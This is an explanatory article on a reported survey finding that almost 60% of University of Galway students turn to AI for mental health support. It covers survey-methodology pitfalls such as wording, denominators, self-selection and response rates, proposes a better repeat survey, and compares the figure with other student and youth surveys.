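# The 2026 Galway student survey on using AI for mental health support: what it shows and how to act on it

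## What the Galway survey reported

In September 2026, Student Independent News (SIN), the student newspaper at the University of Galway in Ireland, reported that almost 60% of the university's students turn to artificial intelligence (AI) for mental health support. Few people did this before OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. By autumn 2026, universities and insurers were regularly publishing figures on how many people discuss their worries with chatbots, or at least ask questions about them.

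The Galway figure is easy to confuse with a national one. *Six in 10 people use AI for mental health advice* (Kitson, 2026) reported the same month that 61% of people surveyed in Ireland had used AI in this way. That result came from the insurers AXA and Laya healthcare, and *'Horrendous stories'* (Wilson) gave it as 60%.

### What is unknown about the survey

Only the headline result of the Galway survey is established. The following are all unknown:

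- who carried out the survey, and for what purpose
- the exact question, and the answers students could choose from
- how many students answered, and how many the organisers asked
- how the organisers reached them (an email to every student, a link on social media and a stall on campus would each draw a different crowd)
- when the students answered, and what period the question asked about
- what the question meant by "AI" and by "mental health support"
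- whether the answers were anonymous
- whether the 60% is a share of everyone who answered, or only of those who use AI
- any other percentage in the results
- any comment from students, counsellors or the university

Student Independent News (SIN) published the finding but may not have run the survey, because it often reports numbers that other people collected. In September 2026 it ran a story by Jake Davis that put the average cost of a year at college in Galway at an estimated €16,064, a figure from research by Switcher.ie. Donovan (2026), in *298 suspected AI cheating cases at University of Galway*, took the count of 298 from an Irish Examiner report based on Freedom of Information data, then added results from a survey by QQI, the Irish state agency for quality in further and higher education. So the newspaper, the students' union, a researcher or a company may have run the mental health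 survey. Each would have reached students in different ways and had different reasons for asking.

The Galway figure comes without details of what "turn to" meant, so it could mean that students had used AI ever, lately or often. A survey published two months later shows how broad the phrase can be. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) announces research on that English university's own students. Under the headline, the text explains that one in four of the 2,020 students who responded said they had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, for mental health support in the previous six months. "Turn to" therefore meant any use in that period, so the figure would count someone who asked a single question five months earlier as well as someone who asks every day.

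The 60% may refer to all the students who answered the Galway survey or only to those who used AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported a result only for adults who already used generative AI. If the Galway result has the same base, the share of all respondents who sought mental health support from AI would be lower than 60%. In a hypothetical example where 80% of respondents used AI for something and 60% of those users had sought mental health support from it, the share of all respondents would be 48%. A hasty summary could still describe that result as 60% of students.

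Anonymity belongs on the list because AI use is a sensitive subject at Galway. The university treats it as academic misconduct when students present AI-generated content as their own work for assessment, and all four students who described their experience of the integrity process to Donovan asked SIN not to name them. Telling a survey about using AI for mental health support is very different from admitting to an AI-written essay, but students who had to give a name or student number might have been reluctant to admit to either, which would lower the reported figure.

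### The newspaper

According to the University of Galway Students' Union's *SIN Newspaper*, SIN replaced an older student periodical called Unity in 2001. It was a 32-page printed tabloid until 2020, when it moved online because of the Covid-19 pandemic. It comes out fortnightly and covers events on and off campus, features, entertainment and opinion. Students, alumni, lecturers and other staff may write for it. Newcomers need no experience. The University of Galway recommends the paper to students as a way to gain some and tells them to attend its weekly meetings.

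Student Independent News (SIN) is published in association with the Students' Union and is editorially independent, but its coverage shows the connection. Before a parliamentary by-election in Galway West in 2026, it carried interviews with the candidates under the union's byline, using its Irish name, Comhaltas na Mac Léinn. It also ran a news story and an opinion piece on the union's protest of 1 September 2026, when students slept in tents in Eyre Square because they could not find housing. This connection doesn't count against the survey, but a reader who gets hold of the original article should check whether the union commissioned the work, since a union that campaigns on student welfare would benefit from a striking number about it.

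SIN had already covered the subject in February 2026, in *Mental health charity calls to block 'extremely harmful' AI tool* (Conroy Garcia, 2026). The paper's reporting on AI can be thorough. For the January story on suspected cheating, Donovan had a statement from the university's academic integrity officer and an interview with the union's vice president for education. Donovan also described the QQI percentages as shares of "learner respondents" and "staff respondents", so readers could tell whom the agency had counted. It is unknown whether the September report was equally careful. One good article by one writer is weak evidence about another article, particularly at a paper whose contributors change as students start and finish their degrees.

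### The number of students

The University of Galway has somewhat more than 20,000 students, according to *New University of Galway SU President takes office today*, a 2026 report by the local radio station Galway Bay FM on the new Students' Union president, Seán de Búrca. A case study from the Higher Education Authority, which oversees Irish universities, gives a slightly lower count of "19,000+" for the 2023–24 academic year (HEA, 2024).

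The survey reported that almost 60% of the students who answered turn to AI for mental health support. If 200 students answered, for example, that would be fewer than 120 people. Applying the percentage to all Galway students gives nearly 12,000, but this projection holds only if the students who answered resemble those who did not.

### General-purpose chatbots and therapy chatbots

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, meaning they can converse on any subject and were not built as health treatments. Each runs on a large language model, a system that a company trains on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to give useful answers and refuse some requests. A student can ask one of them to check a bibliography and later tell it that they cannot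 stop crying, and it will reply to both messages.

A therapy chatbot is designed and tested to deliver psychological support. Its makers might build it around exercises from an established treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that feed their distress, and decide in advance what it should do when a user mentions suicide. Then they try it on people with the condition it is meant for and measure whether those people improve. Some therapy chatbots run on the same sort of language model as ChatGPT, but their purpose and testing distinguish them from general-purpose chatbots. Telling a general-purpose chatbot to behave like a therapist therefore does not make it a therapy chatbot.

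Researchers do not always count the use of therapy chatbots and general-purpose chatbots separately. *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support* (Ueda-Ballmer, 2026) named generative AI and "AI-assisted mental health chatbots" separately but gave one combined figure for young adults who had used them to discuss their problems. The difference matters considerably to anyone deciding how to act on such a figure. A student who uses a tested therapy chatbot is following something close to a self-help programme, while one who uses a general-purpose chatbot is relying on a product made for other purposes. A researcher quoted by Fordham University said that such general-purpose tools are "not meant to be mental health providers", though she also thought they might benefit some people, depending on their needs and circumstances.

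Cara, an AI chatbot that the university introduced for students, is a further complication at Galway. The HEA lists it among the measures that the university's Student Services took in 2023–24 under the heading "Listen". Cara belongs to neither kind, since it answers questions about student life and does not provide treatment. But a student who had asked it how to reach a counsellor could truthfully tick "yes" in a survey about AI and mental health support, unless the question excluded such use.

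### What "mental health support" can cover

Three students might all say they use AI for mental health support. The first felt her heart race in a lecture and asked a chatbot what a panic attack is. The second has to tell his parents he is dropping out of his course, and has the chatbot play his father so he can practise. The third has told a chatbot about her day every night since October instead of seeing a counsellor.

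The first student has mostly just looked something up, as she might have done with a search engine or in a library. The second has used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with another person. Only the third has used one in place of a professional she might otherwise have seen, and people tend to picture her case when they hear a figure like 60%. A yes-or-no question would count all three the same way.

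Surveys define the use of AI for mental health support differently. The University of Bath reported three uses: getting advice when distressed, understanding one's own mental health, and having a personal therapist or coach. The panic attack question fits the second and the nightly talks fit the third, but the rehearsed conversation fits only if "coach" is read broadly. The study that Gawel reported defined such use as emotional support, coping advice or other aid with mental health, and "other aid" could include almost anything. A broad definition suits a researcher who wants to know how far the practice has spread, while a narrow one suits a counselling service that wants to know how many students have stopped looking for a person to talk to. Readers will be misled if they take a result based on the broad definition for one based on the narrow.

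Even users who confide in a chatbot do so for different reasons. *‘It’s just there on your phone’* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes some people who use one as a stopgap while they cannot get care, and others, including long-time therapy patients, who use it to reflect between sessions with a human therapist. The newspaper warned that for vulnerable people, a chatbot can become "something like a relationship". In a survey of young people reported by Insurance Journal (2026), more than three in five users called AI a "life adviser" or a "confidant". These roles differ, because someone who asks an adviser what to do may only want a confidant to listen.

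Most of the young adults in Ueda-Ballmer's study who discussed their mental health with AI did so only occasionally, while about 6% of all respondents regularly spent hours at it. Nobody yet knows whether Galway resembles that study, but if it does, most of the 60% would also be occasional users, and the students a counsellor would most want to hear about would be a small part of that group.

News reports are also a poor guide to a questionnaire's wording. Kitson described the national result as people turning to AI for mental health "support" in one sentence and using it for mental health "advice" in the next. Wilson described them as asking chatbots for "help". Journalists vary their words to avoid repetition, and most readers treat these three as interchangeable, but people answering a survey may not. A student who looked up panic attacks might say yes to "advice" and no to "support".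 Until the survey question is available, "mental health support" in the Galway finding could be the survey's phrase or a reporter's paraphrase.

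## How to check what a figure like 60% can support

A survey percentage depends on what the organisers asked, whom they asked and who chose to answer, and a reader can check each of these separately. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for survey researchers in the United States, requires its members to publish certain details with every result. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists these details in twelve points, which work just as well for a student survey in Galway. They include who paid for the survey, how many people answered, any reward for taking part, and any steps researchers took to keep out bots and repeat answers. Those steps matter for a survey that circulates as an open link, because one student can fill it in several times.

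AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members to supply further details within 30 days of a request, including the counts others need to calculate a response rate. The code does not bind SIN, an Irish student newspaper, but anyone can ask SIN, or whoever ran the survey, for the same information.

### The question and its recall window

AAPOR's *Standards Best Practices* (2022) advises researchers to ask about one concept at a time, because people interpret broad terms in different ways. "Mental health support" is a broad term, and a narrower one can give a very different result. The University of Bath found that one in four students used AI for mental health support, but *One in four students use AI for mental health support* (Waterman, 2026) reports that 8.6% of the same students saw AI as a personal therapist or coach. If the ratio were the same at Galway,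 60% would become about 21%. The ratio may well differ, but a counsellor who wants to know how many students use a chatbot like a therapist should expect a number well below 60%.

Earlier questions can also affect the answer. If students had just answered five questions about stress and waiting lists for counselling, they might count a late-night exchange about exam nerves as mental health support, but after five questions about study habits they might think of it as revision. AAPOR therefore wants researchers to publish the question along with any preceding material that could have influenced the answers.

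The recall window is the period that a question covers. Asking "have you ever" should give a figure at least as high as asking "have you in the past six months", since everyone who says yes to the second should also say yes to the first. In a made-up population, 60% of students might have used AI this way at some point, 30% in the past six months and 10% in the past week.

If students answered a September survey at the start of term, a question about the past six months would also cover the time since March, which for first-years included the end of school and the state exams. The result would then count things that some respondents did before they were Galway students. Without knowing the period or the wording, a reader can conclude only that 60% of respondents said yes to some question about AI and mental health.

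### The denominator

A percentage's denominator is the group it is calculated from, and it often changes partway through a news story. Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a poll for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% of UK adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The 41% who gave ease of access as a reason are 41% of those users, or about 15% of all adults (0.37 × 0.41).

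Skipped questions change the base as well. Suppose 300 Galway students opened the questionnaire, 200 answered the question about AI, and 120 of those said yes. That is 60% of those who answered the question and 40% of those who opened the questionnaire. Gaps like this are normal even in a good survey, because AAPOR recommends letting people skip sensitive questions. The organisers need to print the number of answers beside each percentage and say who saw the question.

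### Recruitment and the margin of error

In a random sample, the organisers pick people by chance from a list of the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. In a convenience sample, they take whoever is easy to reach or chooses to answer. Student organisations often have to use convenience samples. For its autumn 2025 survey on gambling, substance use and mental health, the national students' union, Aontas na Mac Léinn in Éirinn (AMLÉ), recruited students through its mental health podcast and newsletter, social media posts, emails and campus visits. Students who subscribe to a mental health newsletter probably differ from other students in ways related to mental health, one of the subjects the survey covered.

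If the Galway organisers drew a random sample, a standard formula gives the uncertainty that comes from chance alone:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share who said yes, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The square root is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. Going 1.96 times that distance either side of the sample's result gives a range that includes the true figure in about 95 of every 100 random samples.

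| Students who answered | Margin of error at 60% | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | ±4.8 points | 55% to 65% |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 57% to 63% |

A 60% result from 50 students could not establish that a majority of Galway students use AI this way, even if the sample were perfectly random. Increasing a sample from 100 students to 400 halves the margin of error, but halving it again takes 1,600, which is why pollsters rarely survey much more than one or two thousand people.

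The margin of error formula only works for a random sample, because it describes how much results would vary if the organisers repeated the same random draw many times. Suppose instead that 1,000 students answer a survey linked from a mental health account, and that 70% of the account's followers use AI for support while only 40% of all students do. Another 1,000 followers would also give a result close to 70%, so the small margin of error would be correct for the followers, but the result would be about 30 points too high for the university as a whole.

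Survey researchers have objected to this use of the formula for years. In a talk at AAPOR's national conference, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) quoted the association's judgment that a margin of sampling error is "misleading" for an opt-in sample, one whose members volunteered. That judgment comes from the older *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, which also says that even researchers who work with volunteer panels generally agree that the panels have significant biases. AAPOR's current code makes a narrow exception for researchers who explain and test a statistical model that justifies their figure. The survey organisation NORC (2025) notes that statisticians have no agreed way to estimate the variance of opt-in samples. If the SIN article gives a plus-or-minus figure, readers should disregard it unless it is based on a random draw or a detailed model.

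### When users are more likely to answer

A survey can give a figure of 60% when the true share is 43%, even if every student answers truthfully and the organisers count correctly. Suppose 3,000 of 7,000 students use AI for mental health support, and all 7,000 get an email about a survey on AI and mental health. One in ten users answers, because the subject interests them, but only one in twenty non-users does. The survey then has 300 users and 200 non-users, so 60% of its respondents are users.

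This is self-selection bias. If p is the true share of users, and users are k times as likely to answer as everyone else, then

observed share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

To go from an observed share s back to the true one, the reader can turn the formula round: p = s / (s + k(1 − s)). For an observed 60%, it gives these results:

| How likely users are to answer, compared with other students (k) | True share behind an observed 60% |
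|---|---|
| One third as likely | 82% |
| Half as likely | 75% |
| Equally likely | 60% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 43% |
| Three times as likely | 33% |

The formula does not include the number of respondents, so collecting more answers in the same way would not change the error. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a simulation study of biased opt-in surveys, uses a measure called the bias-aware effective sample size, which can be read as the size of a random sample that would be about as inaccurate. For an observed 60% with k = 2, it is about eight, so a random sample of eight students would miss the true figure by about as much, on average, as an emailed survey with thousands of answers.

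Some evidence suggests that people interested in AI are more willing to answer surveys that involve it. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) covers a proposed type of survey panel in which people and AI work together. People who thought they would probably join averaged 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, compared with 3.13 for those who thought they would not. These results concern intentions and attitudes, so they don't show how much more likely an AI user is to complete a real questionnaire.

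Distress could have a similar effect. The University of Bath reported that more than a third of the Bath students with very low wellbeing used AI for mental health support, compared with a quarter of all respondents. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reported that among 675 students at two US institutions, use was greater among those with severe symptoms. So if a survey on mental health attracts distressed students, it will attract more AI users too. But this effect is probably small. Suppose a fifth of students have very low wellbeing, 36% of them use AI for support, and 22% of the others do. Even if the first group were twice as likely to answer, the observed share would rise only from about 25% to 27%, a k of 1.1. For k to reach 2 or 3, the survey would have to attract users through the subject of AI itself or through the place where they found the link.

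*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper about grading AI systems, gives a rough guide to how realistic k = 2 is. In its test, one kind of response was deliberately selected at about twice the rate of the rest, and the resulting bias matched that of a typical online opt-in panel. But the same ratio causes a larger error when a trait is common. It turns a true 5% into 9.5%, and a true 43% into 60%. The paper also gives the correlation between selection and outcome, which is 0.029 when one unit in twenty is in the sample. For a trait that about half of students share, that correlation would produce an error of roughly six points, so the true figure behind an observed 60% would be about 54%, with k near 1.3. A k of 2 or 3 at Galway would therefore mean a sample considerably more biased than a typical opt-in panel. That could happen if the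 survey was shared through a link on a single-issue social media account, but it's less likely if it went out in an email to every student about campus life in general.

### When stigma keeps users away

Some students may be ashamed of confiding in a chatbot and avoid a survey that asks about it. The same formula applies, with k below 1. If users are half as likely to answer as other students, an observed 60% corresponds to a true figure of 75%.

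Students who use AI for mental health support can also answer the survey but deny using it. If one in five of the users who responded said no, and every other answer was honest, then the 60% who said yes are four fifths of the users, and the true share among respondents is again 75%. More privacy might reduce this error, but a higher response rate would not. AAPOR's best-practice guide notes that people may answer sensitive questions more honestly online than to an interviewer. Students would also have had more reason to hold back if they filled in a paper form at a stall with a classmate behind them in the queue.

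Irish students have some reason to hide their use of AI. *I Know I Shouldn't Use It But I Still Do* (2026), an opinion piece in Trinity College Dublin's student newspaper, The University Times, is about people who publicly shun AI but still use it. An opinion piece can't measure how common this is, and disapproval of AI in general is different from shame about needing help. Some students may also have opened the survey because AI interests them, while others closed it out of disapproval or embarrassment. Without evidence from the Galway survey itself, nobody can tell which effect was larger, so it would be wrong to assume that the true figure is below 60%.

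### The response rate and the worst case

The response rate is the share of invited students who answered. It sets a limit on how wrong a figure could be, even for a reader who refuses to guess at k. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, start from the fact that a population consists of people who would answer and people who would not:

share of all students = (share among respondents × response rate) + (share among non-respondents × non-response rate)

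Suppose the organisers invited every student, 10% answered, and 60% of those said they use AI for mental health support. Those respondents make up 0.60 × 0.10, or 6%, of all students. From the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 90% who did not answer use AI this way, to 96%, if all of them do.

The gap between the two limits equals the share who did not answer. If 60% of respondents gave an answer, the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 80% with a 50% response rate, or from 48% to 68% with an 80% response rate. Sending more invitations does not narrow the range if the response rate stays the same. Dominitz and Manski illustrate the effect of nonresponse with a 2024 New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 American voters, which had a response rate of about 1.4%. The conventional calculation put support for Donald Trump at 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5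 points. When they allowed for every possible preference among the voters who did not respond, they got 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

The extremes are implausible. The 6% would be correct only if no non-respondent at Galway had ever sought this kind of help from a chatbot. The bounds are useful because anyone who wants a narrower range has to state an assumption and defend it. If the share among non-respondents is within 10 points of the share among respondents, the range for all students is 51% to 69%. If it is 0 to 20 points lower, the range is 42% to 60%. The 20-point gap is close to the 19-point gap in the earlier case of k = 2.

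A low response rate leaves room for a large error, but the error appears only if people's reasons for answering are related to the subject. *The Global Representativeness Index (2026)*, a paper on how to measure whether samples resemble populations, cites earlier research that found little systematic relationship between response rates and non-response bias. However, *Anchoring Convenience Survey Samples to a Baseline Census for Vaccine Coverage Monitoring* (2025) describes vaccination surveys that were significantly biased despite their enormous samples, with participation of only 5% to 10%. Two Galway surveys could both have a 10% response rate, one after an email headed "Student life survey" and the other after an email headed "Do you talk to ChatGPT about your feelings?" The second would be much more worrying, because its heading reveals the subject and could affect who answers. A reader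 should therefore ask for the text of the invitation along with the response rate.

Readers can do this arithmetic for the Bath survey, which has a published response rate of 9.1%, but not for the Galway survey. If the Galway organisers only posted a link, there may be no response rate to find, because nobody knows how many students saw the post. The best substitute is the share of all students who answered. If 500 out of 20,000 answered, the worst-case range for an observed 60% is 1.5% to 99% of all students.

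### Weighting

Weighting corrects a sample whose make-up differs from the population's by counting each respondent from an under-represented group as more than one person and each respondent from an over-represented group as less than one. Student surveys often need this. In the AMLÉ survey described above, 545 of the 904 respondents were women and 311 were men (Murray, Hughes and Monahan, 2026, *Student Gambling, Substance Use & Mental Health*).

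If a Galway sample had the same mix of women and men, the university had equal numbers of each, and 65% of the women and 50% of the men said yes, weighting would lower the result from 59.6% to 57.5%. This 2.1-point correction is worth making, but it is much smaller than the 17 points that self-selection produces when k = 2.

Weighting by gender cannot remove that larger error either, because it assumes that the women who answered resemble the women who did not, and likewise for the men. If AI users of both sexes were more willing to answer, the weighted figure would still be too high. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) explains that reducing the error requires information from outside the sample. A university knows its students' age, gender, course and year, but not which of them use AI for mental health support. More elaborate methods estimate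 how likely each person was to take part, but OPRE (2024), a research office in the US government, warns that these need strong assumptions. Dominitz and Manski call weighting "useless" when researchers know nothing about the people who did not respond, and they cite earlier work in which weighting could make the bias worse.

It is not known whether the organisers weighted the Galway result. If they did, they should name the variables they used and the source of the population totals, because a reader can learn very little from the phrase "weighted to be representative" alone.

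### A repeat survey at Galway

The university, or the students' union with the university's help, could run a much better survey without great expense. The registry could draw names at random from the student register, which lists everyone in the population, and send the invitations itself so that the researchers never handled the list. Each student would need a single-use link to prevent repeat answers and keep the survey from being passed on to friends.

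The usual sample-size calculation assumes a 50% result, where the margin of error is widest. For a margin of ±5 points, it gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384 answers. Correcting for the limited size of the student body lowers this to 377 for 20,000 students. The exact enrolment hardly matters. In *Student Health Strategies*, Srinivasaragavan (2022) put the university's enrolment at over 18,000, and the number of answers needed for 18,000 students, rounded up, is also 377.

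With a 10% response rate, getting 377 answers would require inviting about 3,770 students, or nearly one in five. Weighting makes a result less precise, so it would increase the number needed. In the New York Times/Siena poll, the allowance for design and weighting was equivalent to losing about a fifth of the sample. With the same allowance, Galway would need about 460 answers and 4,600 invitations.

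The organisers should work on persuading more students to answer before sending more invitations. If 40% responded, 943 invitations would produce the same 377 answers. The margin of error would be the same, but the worst-case range for an observed 60% would narrow from 6–96% to 24–84%. The vaccine-survey paper similarly advises putting most resources into participation.

AAPOR's best-practice guide suggests contacting people several times, at different times of day and with different messages, and offering incentives. University of Galway's *NUI Galway Students, Tell Us What You Think!* describes an incentive that would suit this survey. For a national student survey, the university gave €1 to its student hardship fund for every completed questionnaire. At that rate, 377 answers would cost €377. The university has also run larger surveys on wellbeing, including one during the pandemic that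 covered 5,000 students, according to RTÉ's *A third of NUI Galway students experience depression and anxiety*. The repeat survey could be far smaller, provided the organisers drew its sample at random and followed up with the students who did not reply.

**Questions.** Every respondent should see the same questions, whether or not they use AI, so that the denominator stays the same. The questionnaire could ask:

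1. In the past six months, have you used an AI chatbot to find information about mental health, such as symptoms or treatments?
2. In the past six months, have you used an AI chatbot to get advice on coping with something that was upsetting you?
3. In the past six months, have you talked to an AI chatbot about your feelings in the way you might talk to a therapist or counsellor?

Each question should come with a definition of "AI chatbot" and an instruction not to count Cara, the university's own assistant, and should include "I'd rather not say" as an answer. Students could say yes to all three. Anyone who said yes would then see questions about how often they had done so and whether the chatbot was a general-purpose one, such as ChatGPT, or a therapy chatbot. The organisers should run the survey late enough in the academic year, such as in March or April, that the six-month period starts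 after first-years arrive.

Whoever sends out the questionnaire should first try the questions on a dozen or so students and ask each one what they took the words to mean. If several of them count a search for sleep tips under question 3, the question needs rewriting. The questionnaire should also be available in both Irish and English.

If the original SIN question comes to light, some respondents should get it unchanged. AAPOR's guide advises keeping the wording the same when measuring change. If the wording has to change, it recommends a split ballot, in which a random half of respondents get the old question and the other half get the new one. With 377 answers, each half would have a margin of about ±7 points and the difference between them a margin of about ±10, so only a large effect of wording would show up. Small numbers also limit what the survey can show about therapy-like use.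 If 9% of respondents reported it, that would be 34 students, and any percentage based on those 34 could be off by as much as 17 points. A counselling service that wants to know about this group in detail needs a larger survey or interviews.

The invitation should describe the survey truthfully but broadly, for instance as a survey on student wellbeing and technology, because an email about AI therapy would mostly attract students with something to report about it. After the main survey closes, the organisers could phone 100 randomly chosen non-respondents and ask only the three questions above. This would replace guesses about k with some evidence. If 60% of respondents and 45% of the non-respondents said yes to a question, and the response rate was 10%, the best estimate for all students would be 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 45% = 46.5%. The estimate would still be uncertain, because some of the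 100 would not pick up and a few would be less frank on the phone than online.

**Weighting.** The register gives totals for gender, age, year of study, course and level of degree. The organisers should decide which of these to weight by before they see the results. They should also publish the figures with and without weights, so readers can see if weighting changes a figure by, say, ten points.

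**Care for respondents.** Some of the students who answer will be struggling, and the questions may upset them. AAPOR's guide recommends warning students at the start of the survey or just before the sensitive questions, letting them skip those questions, and giving contact details for sources of help. It also recommends consulting an ethics committee, even where the institution does not require it. In this survey, the warning would fit better just before the sensitive questions, because students would first answer a few easy questions about college life and the invitation could keep its broad title.

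Anonymity encourages honest answers, but it also means that no one can identify a student who writes in a comment box that they want to die. The organisers should either leave out open comment boxes or state beside each one that nobody can respond to what students write there, along with the number of a 24-hour helpline.

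## How the figure compares with other surveys

The Galway figure of almost 60% is well above that of most student surveys, including the University of Bath's one in four. Results elsewhere range from 2.7% of English adolescents to 66% of respondents at a Canadian university. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 surveys and studies and estimates that about 27% of AI users seek mental health support from it. The paper also concludes that an exact estimate is impossible for now, mainly because researchers define the practice in so many ways.

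### The University of Bath study

The Bath study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal JMIR Mental Health in November 2026. Its lead author, Jeffrey Lambert, works on health psychology at the university. Waterman noted that the researchers offered the survey to all students. The response rate was 9.1%, with 2,020 answers, which implies roughly 22,200 invitations. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) gives the exact result as 25.1%, or about 507 students. The 8.6% who saw AI as a personal therapist or coach come to about 174 students, roughly a third of the users.

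More than a third of students with very low wellbeing used AI for support. Students with a declared disability were also more likely than others to do so, though the University of Bath announcement does not give a percentage for them. Use in both groups is above the 25% average, which matters to a counselling service because it is more likely to meet these students.

The researchers warn that their results may not represent students across the UK, because they surveyed a single university and had a low response rate. They are now running a national study at several universities. Anyone applying the result to Galway is also assuming that it holds in another country, with its own health system and student services.

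So few students responded that the worst-case range is nearly useless, with anywhere from 2% to 93% of Bath students possibly having used AI for support. Milder assumptions are more informative. If users were twice as likely as other students to respond, the true share was about 14%, and if they were half as likely, it was about 40%. For the true share to have been 60%, users would have had to be less than a quarter as likely to respond. Embarrassment may keep some people from answering a survey, but probably not on that scale.

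### The AXA and Laya figure for Ireland

The Irish figure of 61% appears to strongly support the Galway one. It comes from the AXA Mind Health Report 2026, for which the polling company Ipsos surveyed 19,000 adults in 18 countries. If Ipsos divided the sample equally among the countries, it surveyed about 1,050 adults in Ireland. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

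The exact question behind the 61% and the period it asked about are not established, and it is also unclear whom the figure covers. Kitson presented it as a share of the people surveyed in Ireland. If that is right, and if 70% of Irish adults use AI for any purpose, then about 87% of AI users in Ireland have sought mental health support or advice from it. That would be much higher than in a study Gawel reported, which Dorit Hadar Shoval discussed with the medical news site Healio. In that study, nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had done so for help with their mental health, and the share was just under half even among users in severe psychological distress. If the Irish 61% instead covers only people who use AI, it falls to about 43% of all adults, which is still high.

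Age makes the two Irish figures harder to reconcile. Bodner and colleagues list a SurveyMonkey poll of 25,030 American adults in which 23% of millennials and 8% of baby boomers used AI for emotional or mental health support. If the same pattern holds in Ireland and 61% of adults of all ages use AI this way, the share among Galway students should be well above 60%. The near-identical results therefore suggest that the surveys asked different questions or that at least one figure is too high, rather than confirming each other.

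An insurer commissioned the report, and insurers that sell health cover have a commercial interest in public attention to mental health. The 61% may still be correct, but this interest is a good reason to ask AXA or Laya for the questionnaire and the Irish results table before citing the number as a fact about the country.

A different survey also produced a figure of 61%. Health Tech World's *Four in 10 UK adults open to AI counselling* (2026) describes a Bournemouth University study of nearly 31,000 adults in 35 countries, in which 61% said they would be happy to use AI for counselling. In the UK, 41% said so. These figures measure willingness rather than actual use.

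### Surveys of students and young people

The Cibyl Student Mental Health Study 2026 is the largest recent student survey in the UK, with 4,637 respondents. A third of them (33%) used an AI tool to help manage their mental health, according to *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) from Wonkhe, a news and analysis site about UK higher education. The makeup of the sample is less reassuring than its size, because a fifth of the respondents were graduates, only 64% were full-time students, and nearly half were over 25. The consulting firm Accenture sponsored the study, with support from the charity Student Minds.

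Only one student survey in this comparison found a higher figure than Galway's. *ChatGPT for mental health support* (Daswani, Wong Koo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 259 of the 392 students surveyed at the University of British Columbia in Canada had used ChatGPT for mental health. The paper gives this as 66.6%, but 259 out of 392 is 66.1%. The printed figure would be correct for 389 answers, so perhaps three students skipped the question.

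The questionnaire for *ChatGPT for mental health support* opens with a statement that the researchers want to understand how students use ChatGPT and other AI tools for academic purposes and mental health support. A student who had never used AI for either purpose could reasonably have closed the page there, though we don't know whether many did.

Of two other student surveys, one gives a lower figure than Bath's and the other a higher one. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* gives 18% for the 675 American students mentioned earlier, who attended an art and design school and a large public university. Fordham University reported that the rate was roughly double among those with moderate or severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 40% of the first-year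 applied psychology students surveyed had used chatbots for this purpose. Psychology students may be more curious than others about what a chatbot would say to someone in distress, and more willing to call the result mental health support.

The best samples come from the United States, where researchers at the RAND research organisation and several universities used survey panels that recruit households at random. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, in which 13.1% had used generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 19.2% from a survey of 1,009 people in November 2025, which asked a slightly different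 question. Among those aged 18 to 21, the figure was 22.2% in the first survey and 24.1% in the second.

By far the lowest figure comes from a much larger English survey, the 2025 OxWell Student Survey, which reaches pupils through their schools and colleges, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*. They found that 662 of 24,132 adolescents (2.7%) had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year.

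The table sets these surveys beside the Galway result. A dash means that the detail is not established.

| Survey | Population | Answers | Recruitment | What counted as use | Recall window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galway, September 2026 | Students at one Irish university | – | – | Turning to AI for mental health support | – | Almost 60% |
| University of Bath | Students at one English university | 2,020 | Invitation to all students, 9.1% answered | Generative AI for mental health support | Six months | 25.1% |
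| Cibyl, in Wonkhe | UK students and recent graduates | 4,637 | – | An AI tool to help manage mental health | Current use | 33% |
| UBC, Daswani and colleagues | Students at one Canadian university | 392 | Introduction named AI and mental health | ChatGPT for mental health | – | 66% |
| Mass General Brigham | Students at two US institutions | 675 | – | AI for mental health | – | 18% |
| US, early 2025, McBain and colleagues | Ages 12 to 21 | 1,058 | Random household panels, 49.8% answered | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | Ever | 13.1% (22.2% at 18 to 21) |
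| US, late 2025, McBain and colleagues | Ages 12 to 21 | 1,009 | Random household panel, 58.4% answered | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% (24.1% at 18 to 21) |
| OxWell, Okechukwu and colleagues | English pupils, mostly aged 11 to 18 | 24,132 | Through schools | AI as one of many sources of mental health support | Past year | 2.7% |
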